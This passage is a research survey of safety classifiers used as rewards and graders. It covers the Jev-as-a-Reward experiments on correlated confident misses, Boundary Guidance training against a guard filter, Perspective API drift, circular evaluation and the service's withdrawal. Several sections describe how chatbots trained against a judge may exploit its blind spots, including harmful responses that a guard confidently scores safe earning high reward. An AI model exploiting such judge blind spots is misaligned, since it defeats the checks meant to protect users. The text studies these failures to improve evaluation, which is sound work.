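*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, November 2026) studied this possibility directly. Jev is a commercial judge that answers a fixed yes-or-no question about a response with a probability instead of written text. Using it for a whole training run costs about two dollars in fees. Systems that use such judges often send only the uncertain cases to a stronger and more expensive model. If p is the probability that a response is harmful, the judge's confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p, and Lee and colleagues treated anything below 0.93 as uncertain. A confident miss is a harmful response that Jev passes with a confidence of at least 0.93, so it never reaches the stronger model.

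In a test before any training, on responses that people had labelled, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses (11.2%) and never confidently flagged a harmless one. Raising the confidence threshold to 0.99 would lower that 11.2% to 1.9%, but the stronger model would then have to check 63% of all responses instead of 19.4%.

Using another guard model as a second opinion would help less than its error rate suggests. With the same share of responses set aside as uncertain, Llama Guard 3 confidently missed 29 of the 267 harmful responses. If its errors were unrelated to Jev's, the number missed by both would be about

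30 × 29/267 ≈ 3.

The actual number was 15. WildGuard had 33 confident misses and shared 16 of them with Jev, compared with about 4 expected by chance. If two judges each missed about 11% of harmful responses and their errors were independent, both would miss just over 1% of them, but Jev and Llama Guard 3 both miss 5.6%.

### The share and the amount of passed harm

Lee and colleagues then trained two chatbots, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with Jev's probabilities as the reward. On harmful prompts the reward was 1 − p. On other prompts it was 1 minus the probability that the response was a refusal, and some runs added a score for helpfulness. Each run had 300 steps, and at each step the chatbot wrote eight responses to each of 32 prompts. Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b evaluated the responses, but their judgments were not used in training.

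Lee and colleagues tracked two quantities, both based on the number of confident misses:

share = confident misses ÷ all harmful responses

amount = confident misses ÷ all responses to harmful prompts.

The amount equals the share multiplied by the overall rate of harmful responses, so the share can rise while the amount falls. During the first 50 steps of one Llama run, Qwen3Guard judged 103 of every 1,000 responses to harmful prompts to be harmful, and Jev confidently passed about 15 of those. In the second half of the run, 30 of every 1,000 were harmful, and Jev confidently passed about 5. The amount fell from 1.5% to 0.5% of all responses to harmful prompts, and users would have received fewer harmful responses overall as well. The share rose from 14% to 18% of harmful responses, which on its own could suggest that the chatbot was learning to exploit the judge.

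The amount of harm that Jev missed fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, as judged by Qwen3Guard, and the fall was statistically significant in seven. As judged by gpt-oss, it fell in 10 of the 11. Missed harm rose as a share of the remaining harm in most runs, so training against Jev removed the harm it could detect faster than the harm it missed, but reduced both. The worked example above, in which missed harm grows slightly, assumed a reward of exactly 1 for every passed response. Jev's probabilities are more finely graded, and this difference affected the result.

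### Why yes-or-no rewards did worse

In another condition, Lee and colleagues kept Jev as the judge but rounded its answer, giving a reward of 1 if p was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. They also tried WildGuard's probability in place of Jev's. The table shows how much confidently passed harm there was on Llama, early and late in training, for two runs of each kind.

| Reward | Judged by Qwen3Guard | Judged by gpt-oss |
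|---|---|---|
| Jev, probability | 1.48% → 0.54%; 1.74% → 1.30% | 0.70% → 0.44%; 1.12% → 0.72% |
| Jev, probability plus helpfulness | 1.25% → 0.47%; 1.43% → 0.47% | 0.45% → 0.41%; 0.84% → 0.45% |
| Jev, yes or no | 2.41% → 3.93%; 2.00% → 3.74% | 1.42% → 1.98%; 1.49% → 2.16% |
| WildGuard, probability | 0.27% → 0.21%; 0.16% → 0.21% | 0.95% → 2.01%; 1.18% → 1.54% |

With the yes-or-no reward, passed harm rose in both runs, and the rise was significant when Qwen3Guard was the judge. A standard safety test would not have revealed this, because on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, these chatbots' rate of harmful replies fell from 28.7% before training to about 16% after. The rise is less certain than it looks, because when Lee and colleagues later split the prompts by subject, it was significant for only about a tenth of the harmful prompts, and gpt-oss did not confirm it there.

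Part of the explanation is the training algorithm, GRPO, which compares the eight responses to a prompt and makes those with rewards above the group's average more likely. Suppose Jev gives eight responses these probabilities of being harmful: 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.45. All are below 0.5, so under the yes-or-no rule each response earns a reward of 1. No reward differs from the average, so the model learns nothing from the prompt.

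With probabilities as rewards, the same responses receive rewards between 0.55 and 0.98, with an average of about 0.85. Training favours the best response because it scores above the average and discourages the worst because it scores below, although Jev would have passed both. On Llama, 92% of the groups for harmful prompts gave no signal under the yes-or-no reward, compared with 70–75% under the probability reward. Alibaba's researchers dealt with the same problem by dropping prompts for which all eight responses were safe or all eight were unsafe.

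Rounding also removes differences among the responses that Jev confidently passes. Under the yes-or-no rule, a harmful response with p at 0.06 and a refusal with p at 0.01 both receive a reward of 1. Under the probability rule, they receive 0.94 and 0.99, and this small difference still pushes the chatbot towards the refusal. This may be why the amount of harm that Jev passed fell only under the probability reward, but Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation or try rewards with three or five levels.

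### The split verdict on WildGuard

For the chatbots trained with WildGuard, Qwen3Guard measured almost no change in passed harm, while gpt-oss measured a rise in both runs, significant in one. Of the 310 late responses from these chatbots that gpt-oss labelled harmful, Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 unsafe. Both chatbots ended with worse scores than the original Llama on StrongREJECT, another test of harmful requests.

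A team that trained with WildGuard and checked the result only with Qwen3Guard would have concluded that its chatbot was nearly free of harm, because the overall rate of harmful responses measured by Qwen3Guard fell from about 9% to 0.5%. The gpt-oss results differed, but they may be wrong, since Lee and colleagues had no people check these responses. The choice of measuring model can still decide whether an experiment counts as a success, which is a good reason to use at least two models of different kinds.

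### Safety, refusals and helpfulness

The next table shows the chatbots at the end of training, again with two runs of each kind. The second column is the rate of harmful replies on HarmBench. The third is the rate of refusals on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of safe prompts that look harmful. The last is how often gpt-oss preferred a chatbot's answers to ordinary requests over the original model's, so 50% means no change.

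| Chatbot and reward | Harmful replies | Refusals of safe prompts | Answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 28.7% | 28.7% | 50% |
| Llama, Jev probability | 4.0%; 15.3% | 25.6%; 15.7% | 22.7%; 34.1% |
| Llama, with helpfulness | 1.7%; 3.3% | 42.8%; 22.9% | 59.4%; 53.2% |
| Llama, WildGuard | 4.0%; 6.3% | 59.1%; 19.6% | 40.3%; 45.2% |
| Qwen, untrained | 24.0% | 17.9% | 50% |
| Qwen, Jev probability | 5.3%; 4.7% | 47.8%; 76.9% | 16.8%; 19.7% |
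| Qwen, with helpfulness | 2.7%; 11.7% | 70.2%; 26.6% | 44.1%; 46.5% |

Using Jev's probability as a reward made both chatbots much safer, with no need to train a new reward model. It also made their ordinary answers worse, but adding a reward for helpfulness reversed most or all of this decline. Every Qwen run in the table still refused more safe prompts than the original model, in one case more than four times as many.

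Two runs with the same reward often differ more than runs with different rewards. With the helpfulness reward, one Qwen chatbot refused 70.2% of the safe prompts and the other refused 26.6%. The results also depend on when training stops. In one Llama run, where the reward was a yes-or-no verdict from OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini, the rate of harmful replies was 73% after 100 steps and 1.7% after 200. With two runs per condition, the direction of the safety results is fairly secure, but their size is not. The Qwen and Llama models are also small by current standards, at 7 to 8 billion parameters, and Lee and colleagues trained only an added set of weights, not the whole model.

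### What the human audit found

The figures for harmful responses that were passed come from models judging other models. As a check, Lee and colleagues had two people label 200 responses from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs with the probability reward. The sample included 60 responses that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had labelled "unsafe" or "controversial". Only 13.3% of these 60 were harmful according to the final human labels, so Qwen3Guard's labels had greatly inflated the count of harmful responses that Jev confidently passed. An estimated 0.1% of the responses that both Jev and Qwen3Guard rated safe were harmful.

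The annotators seldom agreed about what was harmful. Their chance-corrected agreement (kappa) was only 0.21, and they never both labelled the same confident miss harmful. In the 29 cases where they disagreed, the final label followed one designated annotator. A third of the 60 responses would count as harmful if one vote were enough, and none would if both were required. These results fit Lee and colleagues' suggestion that the judges' shared errors lie in an area that people also find unclear.

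The whole sample contained 10 confident misses, according to the final labels. The model gpt-4o-mini, which served as the stronger judge for uncertain cases, caught none of them. Two frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each caught one, and it was the same one. This does not necessarily show that even the best judges share Jev's errors, because a frontier model that calls a response harmless is not clearly wrong when two people cannot agree that it is harmful.

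The audit covers only the end of training, so it can't show whether passed harm fell by human standards. It also leaves out the yes-or-no and WildGuard runs. The study's favorable findings about Jev and its warnings about the other rewards therefore depend on Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss, which agreed with each other moderately.

### Checking a judge before and after it changes

Lee and colleagues turned their experiment into a procedure for testing any judge that returns probabilities. A team first fixes the question and the confidence threshold, using the lowest threshold at which the judge's confident answers are at least 95% accurate on a small labelled set. It then measures the direction and overlap of the judge's errors on fixed text. During training, it uses two outside models to track the share and amount of harm that the judge passes, and rejects the reward if the amount rises significantly.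 Finally, people label a sample of what the judge confidently passed. Lee and colleagues set only the threshold rule in advance and derived the other criteria from their results, so nobody has yet tested the full procedure on a new case.

A judge that runs as an online service may change during a project, as with Perspective, whose scores could shift without notice. For this reason, *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) repeated its evaluation with a classifier that anyone can download, and found the same relative results.

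Lee and colleagues' rule is to repeat the tests on fixed text and the measurements during training for a new version of a judge, and to repeat the whole procedure for a different judge. They tried this when Jev moved from version 1.13.0 to 1.14.0. Rescoring 4,324 responses cost 14 cents. The two versions agreed on 98.2% to 99.3% of the responses, depending on the dataset, and the new version had 29 confident misses, compared with 30 for the old one. They kept the threshold at 0.93 because recalculating it would have lowered it to 0.86 based on one or two examples.

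The training half of this check was less well controlled because all the Llama runs used the old version of Jev and all the Qwen runs used the new one, so both the chatbot and the judge changed. If Qwen happened to be easier to train safely, the new version could have worked worse as a reward without anyone noticing.

### Training a model to suit the filter behind it

Many deployed chatbots have a guard model behind them that replaces unsafe responses with a refusal. Developers who train the chatbot to avoid being filtered encourage responses that fall just on the safe side of the guard model's threshold, where its errors are most common. Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, propose training the chatbot to stay away from the threshold on either side. Their method, Boundary Guidance, uses

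reward = helpfulness + |t − 0.5|,

where t is the guard model's probability that the response is unsafe. A response with t at 0.55 earns only 0.05 from the second term, while one at 0.02 or 0.98 earns 0.48. Rewarding a plainly unsafe response seems odd, but the filter will block it, so the user sees a refusal. They prove that the value of the whole system is lowest at the threshold, provided that a higher score really does mean a higher chance of harm.

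Ball and Haupt tested the method on four chatbots with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using Llama Guard 2 as the filter and GPT-4.1 to grade what users would see. Harmfulness fell for all four. GPT-4.1's harmfulness score for the 7-billion-parameter model, for example, fell from 0.19 to 0.04. Helpfulness rose or stayed about the same. Without the helpfulness term, the three larger models did about as well, but the smallest ended up refusing nearly everything, as Qwen3-4B did with its guard-only reward. Weaker filters also caused problems. With the 2-billion-parameter ShieldGemma as the filter and no helpfulness term, the 7-billion-parameter model's helpfulness score fell from 2.99 to 2.10.

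The method's main risk is that the guard model will confidently rate a harmful response as safe. A harmful response that the guard model gives a 2% probability of being unsafe earns almost the highest possible reward and passes the filter. Ball and Haupt acknowledge that training could make such responses more common. GPT-4.1's grades suggest that this did not happen on a large scale, but Lee and colleagues' results give some reason for doubt, since strong general-purpose models also passed most of the harmful content that Jev confidently missed.

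Boundary Guidance could also make it less useful to send uncertain cases to a stronger judge. After training, 97% of the 7-billion-parameter model's responses to jailbreak prompts (attempts to trick a chatbot into misbehaving) had scores below 0.1 or above 0.9, up from 87%. The stronger judge would have few uncertain cases to review and would never see harmful responses that the classifier confidently scored as safe. Ball and Haupt leave open what happens when developers train a chatbot with one classifier and deploy it with another, as they would whenever the filter's maker released a new version.

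## Case reports: reused judges that failed

When a classifier's maker updates it, older results based on its scores may no longer be comparable with newer ones. Researchers who had used Perspective for years to grade language models discovered this in 2023.

### Silent retraining

Jigsaw built Perspective to help moderators, who benefit from regular retraining because people invent new insults. Researchers, however, used it as if it were a fixed measure. RealToxicityPrompts collected about 100,000 sentences from web pages, taking 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale. It split each sentence into a prompt and a continuation, scored both, and counted a prompt as toxic if it scored above 0.5. Anyone who tests a language model on the dataset scores the model's continuations with the current version of Perspective, but the prompts come with their scores from 2020.

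Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the whole dataset with Perspective in February 2023. About 10,000 prompts previously labelled toxic no longer were, and 232 became toxic under the new scores. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%, although the paper gives 49%. The number of full sentences scoring in the top quarter of the scale fell from 25,000 to 5,228.

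The newer version may well have been better. Words such as "black", "white" and "sex" were common in the prompts that stopped counting as toxic, and some of the largest drops were for prompts with non-American names or technical terms such as "Bitcoin". The largest increases were mostly for prompts containing slurs. The problem came from mixing versions, because teams commonly kept the 2020 scores for the prompts and used new scores only for the continuations. As a result, the current version scored about half of their "toxic" prompts as harmless. A mild prompt tends to produce a mild continuation, so the models looked less toxic than they would have with new scores for both.

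The HELM benchmark had a similar problem because its toxicity ranking combined scores from different versions of Perspective. HELM has each model continue the same 1,000 prompts five times and reports the share of continuations that score as toxic. It kept each model's result from when the model was added. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the saved text of all 37 models in April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old. The toxic share changed for 13 models, which led to 24 changes of rank. The table shows four of the models, with the least toxic model ranked first.

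| Model | Toxic share, before and after | Rank, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-curie-001 | 10.7% → 9.0% | 35 → 23 |
| OpenAI text-babbage-001 | 10.4% → 9.5% | 32 → 27 |
| OpenAI text-davinci-002 | 10.1% → 10.1% | 31 → 34 |
| Anthropic stanford-online-all-v4-s3 | 9.3% → 9.5% | 26 → 31 |

One OpenAI model fell three places although its result stayed the same. Many models had such similar results that small changes reordered them. With a few thousand continuations per model, a rate near 10% has a random error of about half a percentage point, so several of these ranks were never reliable. The least toxic models stayed near the top. Most of them came from Cohere, where Pozzobon and colleagues worked.

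Changes to Perspective also distorted comparisons between detoxification methods. UDDIA, a method from late 2022, had a published score of 33.2% for expected maximum toxicity, which is the highest score among 25 continuations of each prompt, averaged across prompts. A few months later, the same text scored 23.6%. Scores did not fall evenly across methods, so UDDIA now looked more toxic relative to its competitors than its paper had reported. The paper had copied the older methods' published scores, a common practice that saves time but assumes that Perspective has not changed.

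Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that explained such large differences. They detected the differences only by rescoring text that other researchers had published or shared, so they could not check studies whose model output was private. They recommended that researchers publish their models' output with the scoring date, and rescore earlier work before comparing anything with it. A benchmark that keeps adding models should also rescore a fixed control set each time, and rescore every model if the control scores have changed. Pozzobon and colleagues asked the makers of services like Perspective to number their versions, but Perspective still had no version identifier in 2026.

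### Toxicity scores as a measure of incivility

Political scientists used Perspective to study whether politicians are becoming ruder, because it could score far more text than people could read. *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter* (Frimer, Aujla and colleagues, 2022) scored 1.3 million tweets with it, all posted by members of the US Congress between 2009 and 2019. The average score rose from 11.8 to 14.5 on a scale of 0 to 100, which the paper reports as a 23% rise in incivility. Both averages are low. Even the two tweets and two speeches chosen to illustrate high incivility, one of which calls a health bill a "dead, rotten, stinking fish", scored between 45 and 49, below the toxicity threshold used for RealToxicityPrompts (0.5, or 50 on this scale).

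Gervais, Dye and Chin compared Perspective's scores for congressional tweets with human coding of political incivility in *Incivility or Invalidity?* (2025). As Hartmann and colleagues report, the F1 score was at most 0.33, whatever threshold they used. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged tweets that really are uncivil:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

A perfect classifier scores 1. A classifier scores 0.33 if it catches a third of the uncivil tweets and two-thirds of its flags are wrong, or if it catches all of them and four out of five flags are wrong. Hartmann and colleagues do not report what percentage of the tweets were uncivil, so Perspective's 0.33 is hard to judge. If 20% were uncivil, Perspective did no better than flagging every tweet, which would also score 0.33. If 5% were uncivil, flagging every tweet would score only about 0.10, and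 Perspective had a real but weak ability to find uncivil tweets.

A classifier this poor at sorting single tweets can still detect a trend. Random errors largely cancel out over a million tweets, so a rise in the average can reflect a real increase in rudeness. Before relying on the tool, Frimer and colleagues found that its scores had a correlation of 0.627 with people's ratings and that its accuracy did not depend on the politician's party. Congressional incivility also generally rose on three other measures, based on hate speech, uncivil words and swear words. Retraining of Perspective is unlikely to explain the rise, because the team sent it one text per second, and at that rate 1.3 million tweets take about 15 days. Hartmann and colleagues cite this study as one that measures incivility with a toxicity score without acknowledging the mismatch. Their criticism of the construct is fair,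 but they give the validation too little credit.

Averaging does not remove errors that all point in the same direction. Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, had already shown this with three television programmes: PBS NewsHour, MSNBC's *The Rachel Maddow Show* and *Hannity* on Fox News. They chose 219 passages of about 200 words from transcripts covering 17 days in February 2019. Two people rated each passage on four ten-point scales, such as polite to rude and calm to agitated. On average, the raters found PBS the most civil, followed by MSNBC and then Fox. Perspective also put Fox last, but it scored PBS as significantly less civil than MSNBC.

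The errors followed a pattern. Incivility on Fox was often name-calling, which resembles the online comments that Perspective was trained on, while on MSNBC it was more often sarcasm. People rated one sarcastic passage, about whether the president would really declare a national emergency, 7.5 out of 10 for incivility, but Perspective gave it 0.12. Words common in ordinary news reports, including "Black", "gay" and "Muslim", raised the scores of civil passages. Perspective's scores for these passages correlated with human ratings at 0.51, not far below the figure that Frimer and colleagues took as validation, yet the classifier still put two of the three programmes in the wrong order.

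Perspective's 501-character limit may explain part of the mismatch. If the limit already applied, the human raters judged more than twice as much of each passage as the classifier did. The limit cannot fully explain the mismatch, because Perspective also did badly when Hede and colleagues scored speaker turns separately and counted the toxic ones in each programme, with a correlation of only 0.29 with human counts. The limit may also matter for the work of Frimer and colleagues, who also scored speeches and write that Perspective can analyse up to 3,000 characters.

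A study of politicians faces an equivalent danger if two parties, or two decades, are rude in different ways. If one party uses insults and the other sarcasm, the first will score as less civil on a toxicity classifier even when people would not judge it so. A shift from sarcasm to insults over ten years would likewise look like rising incivility. Frimer and colleagues' check on parties makes the first error less likely in their data, but it does not address changes in style over time.

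These findings only partly changed practice. *Political Elites in the Attention Economy* (2024) applied Detoxify to legislators' posts, assuming that Perspective's definition of toxicity covers political incivility. It did set its own threshold, 0.82, using hand-annotated posts. Motte studied offensive tweets by members of Congress from 2017 to 2022, keeping Perspective as the main measure and adding a language model as a second one. Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026) used Perspective in its final year to score X posts about the 2024 US election, though they were measuring toxicity, which is closer to what the tool was built for.

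*Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) used GPT-4.1 as its main measure and Perspective as a check. The two agreed on differences between parties. But Perspective's scores showed no rise over time, and their relationship with the strength of a country's democracy ran in the opposite direction. The paper attributes these results to Perspective's instability and its weakness outside English. The language explanation is plausible, since Hartmann and colleagues found that Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Instability from retraining, however, could hide a rise only if the researchers scored texts from different years at different times. Because the paper counts Perspective's agreement as support but attributes its disagreement to Perspective's flaws, the check only weakly supports the GPT-4.1 results.

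### Circular evaluation

A researcher who grades a detoxified model with Perspective may be using a tool that also helped to make the model. Hartmann and colleagues call this a loop, and their examples include RealToxicityPrompts and DExperts, a method for making an existing language model less toxic. DExperts uses two extra models, an "expert" fine-tuned on harmless text and an "anti-expert" fine-tuned on toxic text. As the main model generates text, DExperts makes a word more likely if the expert gives it a higher probability than the anti-expert does, and less likely if the expert gives it a lower one.

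According to Hartmann and colleagues, the training labels for this method came from Perspective scores. Researchers then tested it on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, which had been sorted into toxic and harmless by Perspective score, and used Perspective to grade the continuations.

Suppose Perspective gives a harmless phrase in African-American English a toxicity score of 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the phrase ends up in the anti-expert's training text, and DExperts learns to avoid it. In the test, a rival method that removes only real insults gets a worse grade than DExperts because it still sometimes writes the phrase. A researcher choosing between the two would pick DExperts, which has copied the classifier's mistake.

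If people labelled the training text, the training data and the grader may share those people's mistakes, but the training data will not contain the additional errors that Perspective makes. The evaluation is then less circular, as in Faal and colleagues' experiment, where Jigsaw's human labels trained the reward and Perspective graded the result.

Filtering the pretraining corpus with the same tool would add another stage to this loop, but Hartmann and colleagues draw the stages from different systems rather than following one model through all of them.

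Hartmann and colleagues argue that errors grow as they pass around the loop, but other researchers have measured only parts of it, in audits and training experiments. The claim is also easy to overstate. Welbl and colleagues' human raters agreed that the filtered models were less toxic on average, so an improvement can be real even if circular grading exaggerates it.

A direct test would have people who speak the dialects concerned rate existing output from several detoxification methods, some trained on Perspective's labels and some not. If the loop amplifies errors, the methods trained on Perspective's labels should lose more of their lead when people, rather than Perspective, grade the output.

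No single discovery exposed this problem, and no benchmark's makers had to withdraw a result because of it. The response has mostly been advice to keep the grader separate from the tool used in training. Hartmann and colleagues include this separation among their ten requirements for a successor.

### Withdrawal

Researchers who relied on Perspective also depended on Jigsaw to keep running it. Jigsaw stopped considering requests for access or higher quotas after February 2026 and will end the service on 31 December. It offers no direct help with migration. It attributes the closure to advances in AI, lower demand for a separate tool of this kind, and a change in its own mission.

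Once Perspective closes, researchers will no longer be able to use Pozzobon and colleagues' main remedy, which is to rescore old text with Perspective. They won't be able to check whether a published score was right, or score a new model's output in the same way as the output of earlier models.

Hartmann and colleagues responded by archiving Perspective scores. Between 22 May and 28 August 2026 they submitted 6,162,826 records from 77 datasets and obtained scores for 5,897,618 (95.7%). Most failures were in languages that Perspective did not support, such as Turkish and Finnish. The largest dataset is Civil Comments, with almost 2 million records, and the archive also covers RealToxicityPrompts and the Wikipedia comments used in Jigsaw's early work. Two of the 77 datasets duplicate others on the list, so the totals count those records twice.

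Each record has scores for toxicity and five narrower attributes, along with the time of the query. The archive omits the texts for licensing and privacy reasons, so users have to get them from the original datasets. Some social media posts may no longer be available.

Researchers can use the archive to test a replacement by running a new classifier on the same texts and seeing where its scores differ from Perspective's. RealToxicityPrompts now also has scores from 2020, 2023 and 2026, so researchers could measure how far the service drifted. But the archive cannot score new text or recover the versions that produced a decade of earlier results. If Jigsaw updated the model during the three months of archiving, the query times alone would not show it. A formula that converts a new classifier's scores into Perspective's could match the averages while getting individual texts or dialects wrong.

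Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the model versions for each language, the annotation guidelines and the remaining score distributions. They cite Dynabench, a benchmarking platform that began inside Meta and moved to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022 instead of closing. For new projects, they recommend human labels where possible, or downloadable classifiers with clear version numbers. Political scientists who replace Perspective with GPT-4.1 get a more capable judge but still depend on a company that can change or retire the model.

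### Failures outside Perspective

Downloadable classifiers avoid silent retraining and sudden withdrawal, but they can still measure the wrong construct. A study that uses Detoxify to compare the civility of two parties raises the same question about insults and sarcasm as one that uses Perspective.

In 2022 the German non-profit LAION released LAION-5B, a dataset of links to more than five billion captioned images, each with a classifier's estimate of how likely the image was to be unsafe. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset contained links to suspected child sexual abuse material, and LAION withdrew it. The classifier's score did not show whether an image was illegal, and LAION had left users to decide which images to exclude. LAION released a revised version in 2024 after removing links that child-protection organisations had helped to identify.

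Guard models have a shorter record. The failures with the best evidence come from experiments rather than products in use. In one experiment, a chatbot trained with Qwen3Guard as its only source of reward learned to refuse almost everything.

Perspective dominates these cases partly because it was more open to study than its closed competitors, so the amount of criticism does not show that it was worse. For example, only someone who had saved old scores and the texts that received them could detect an unannounced change in OpenAI's moderation service.
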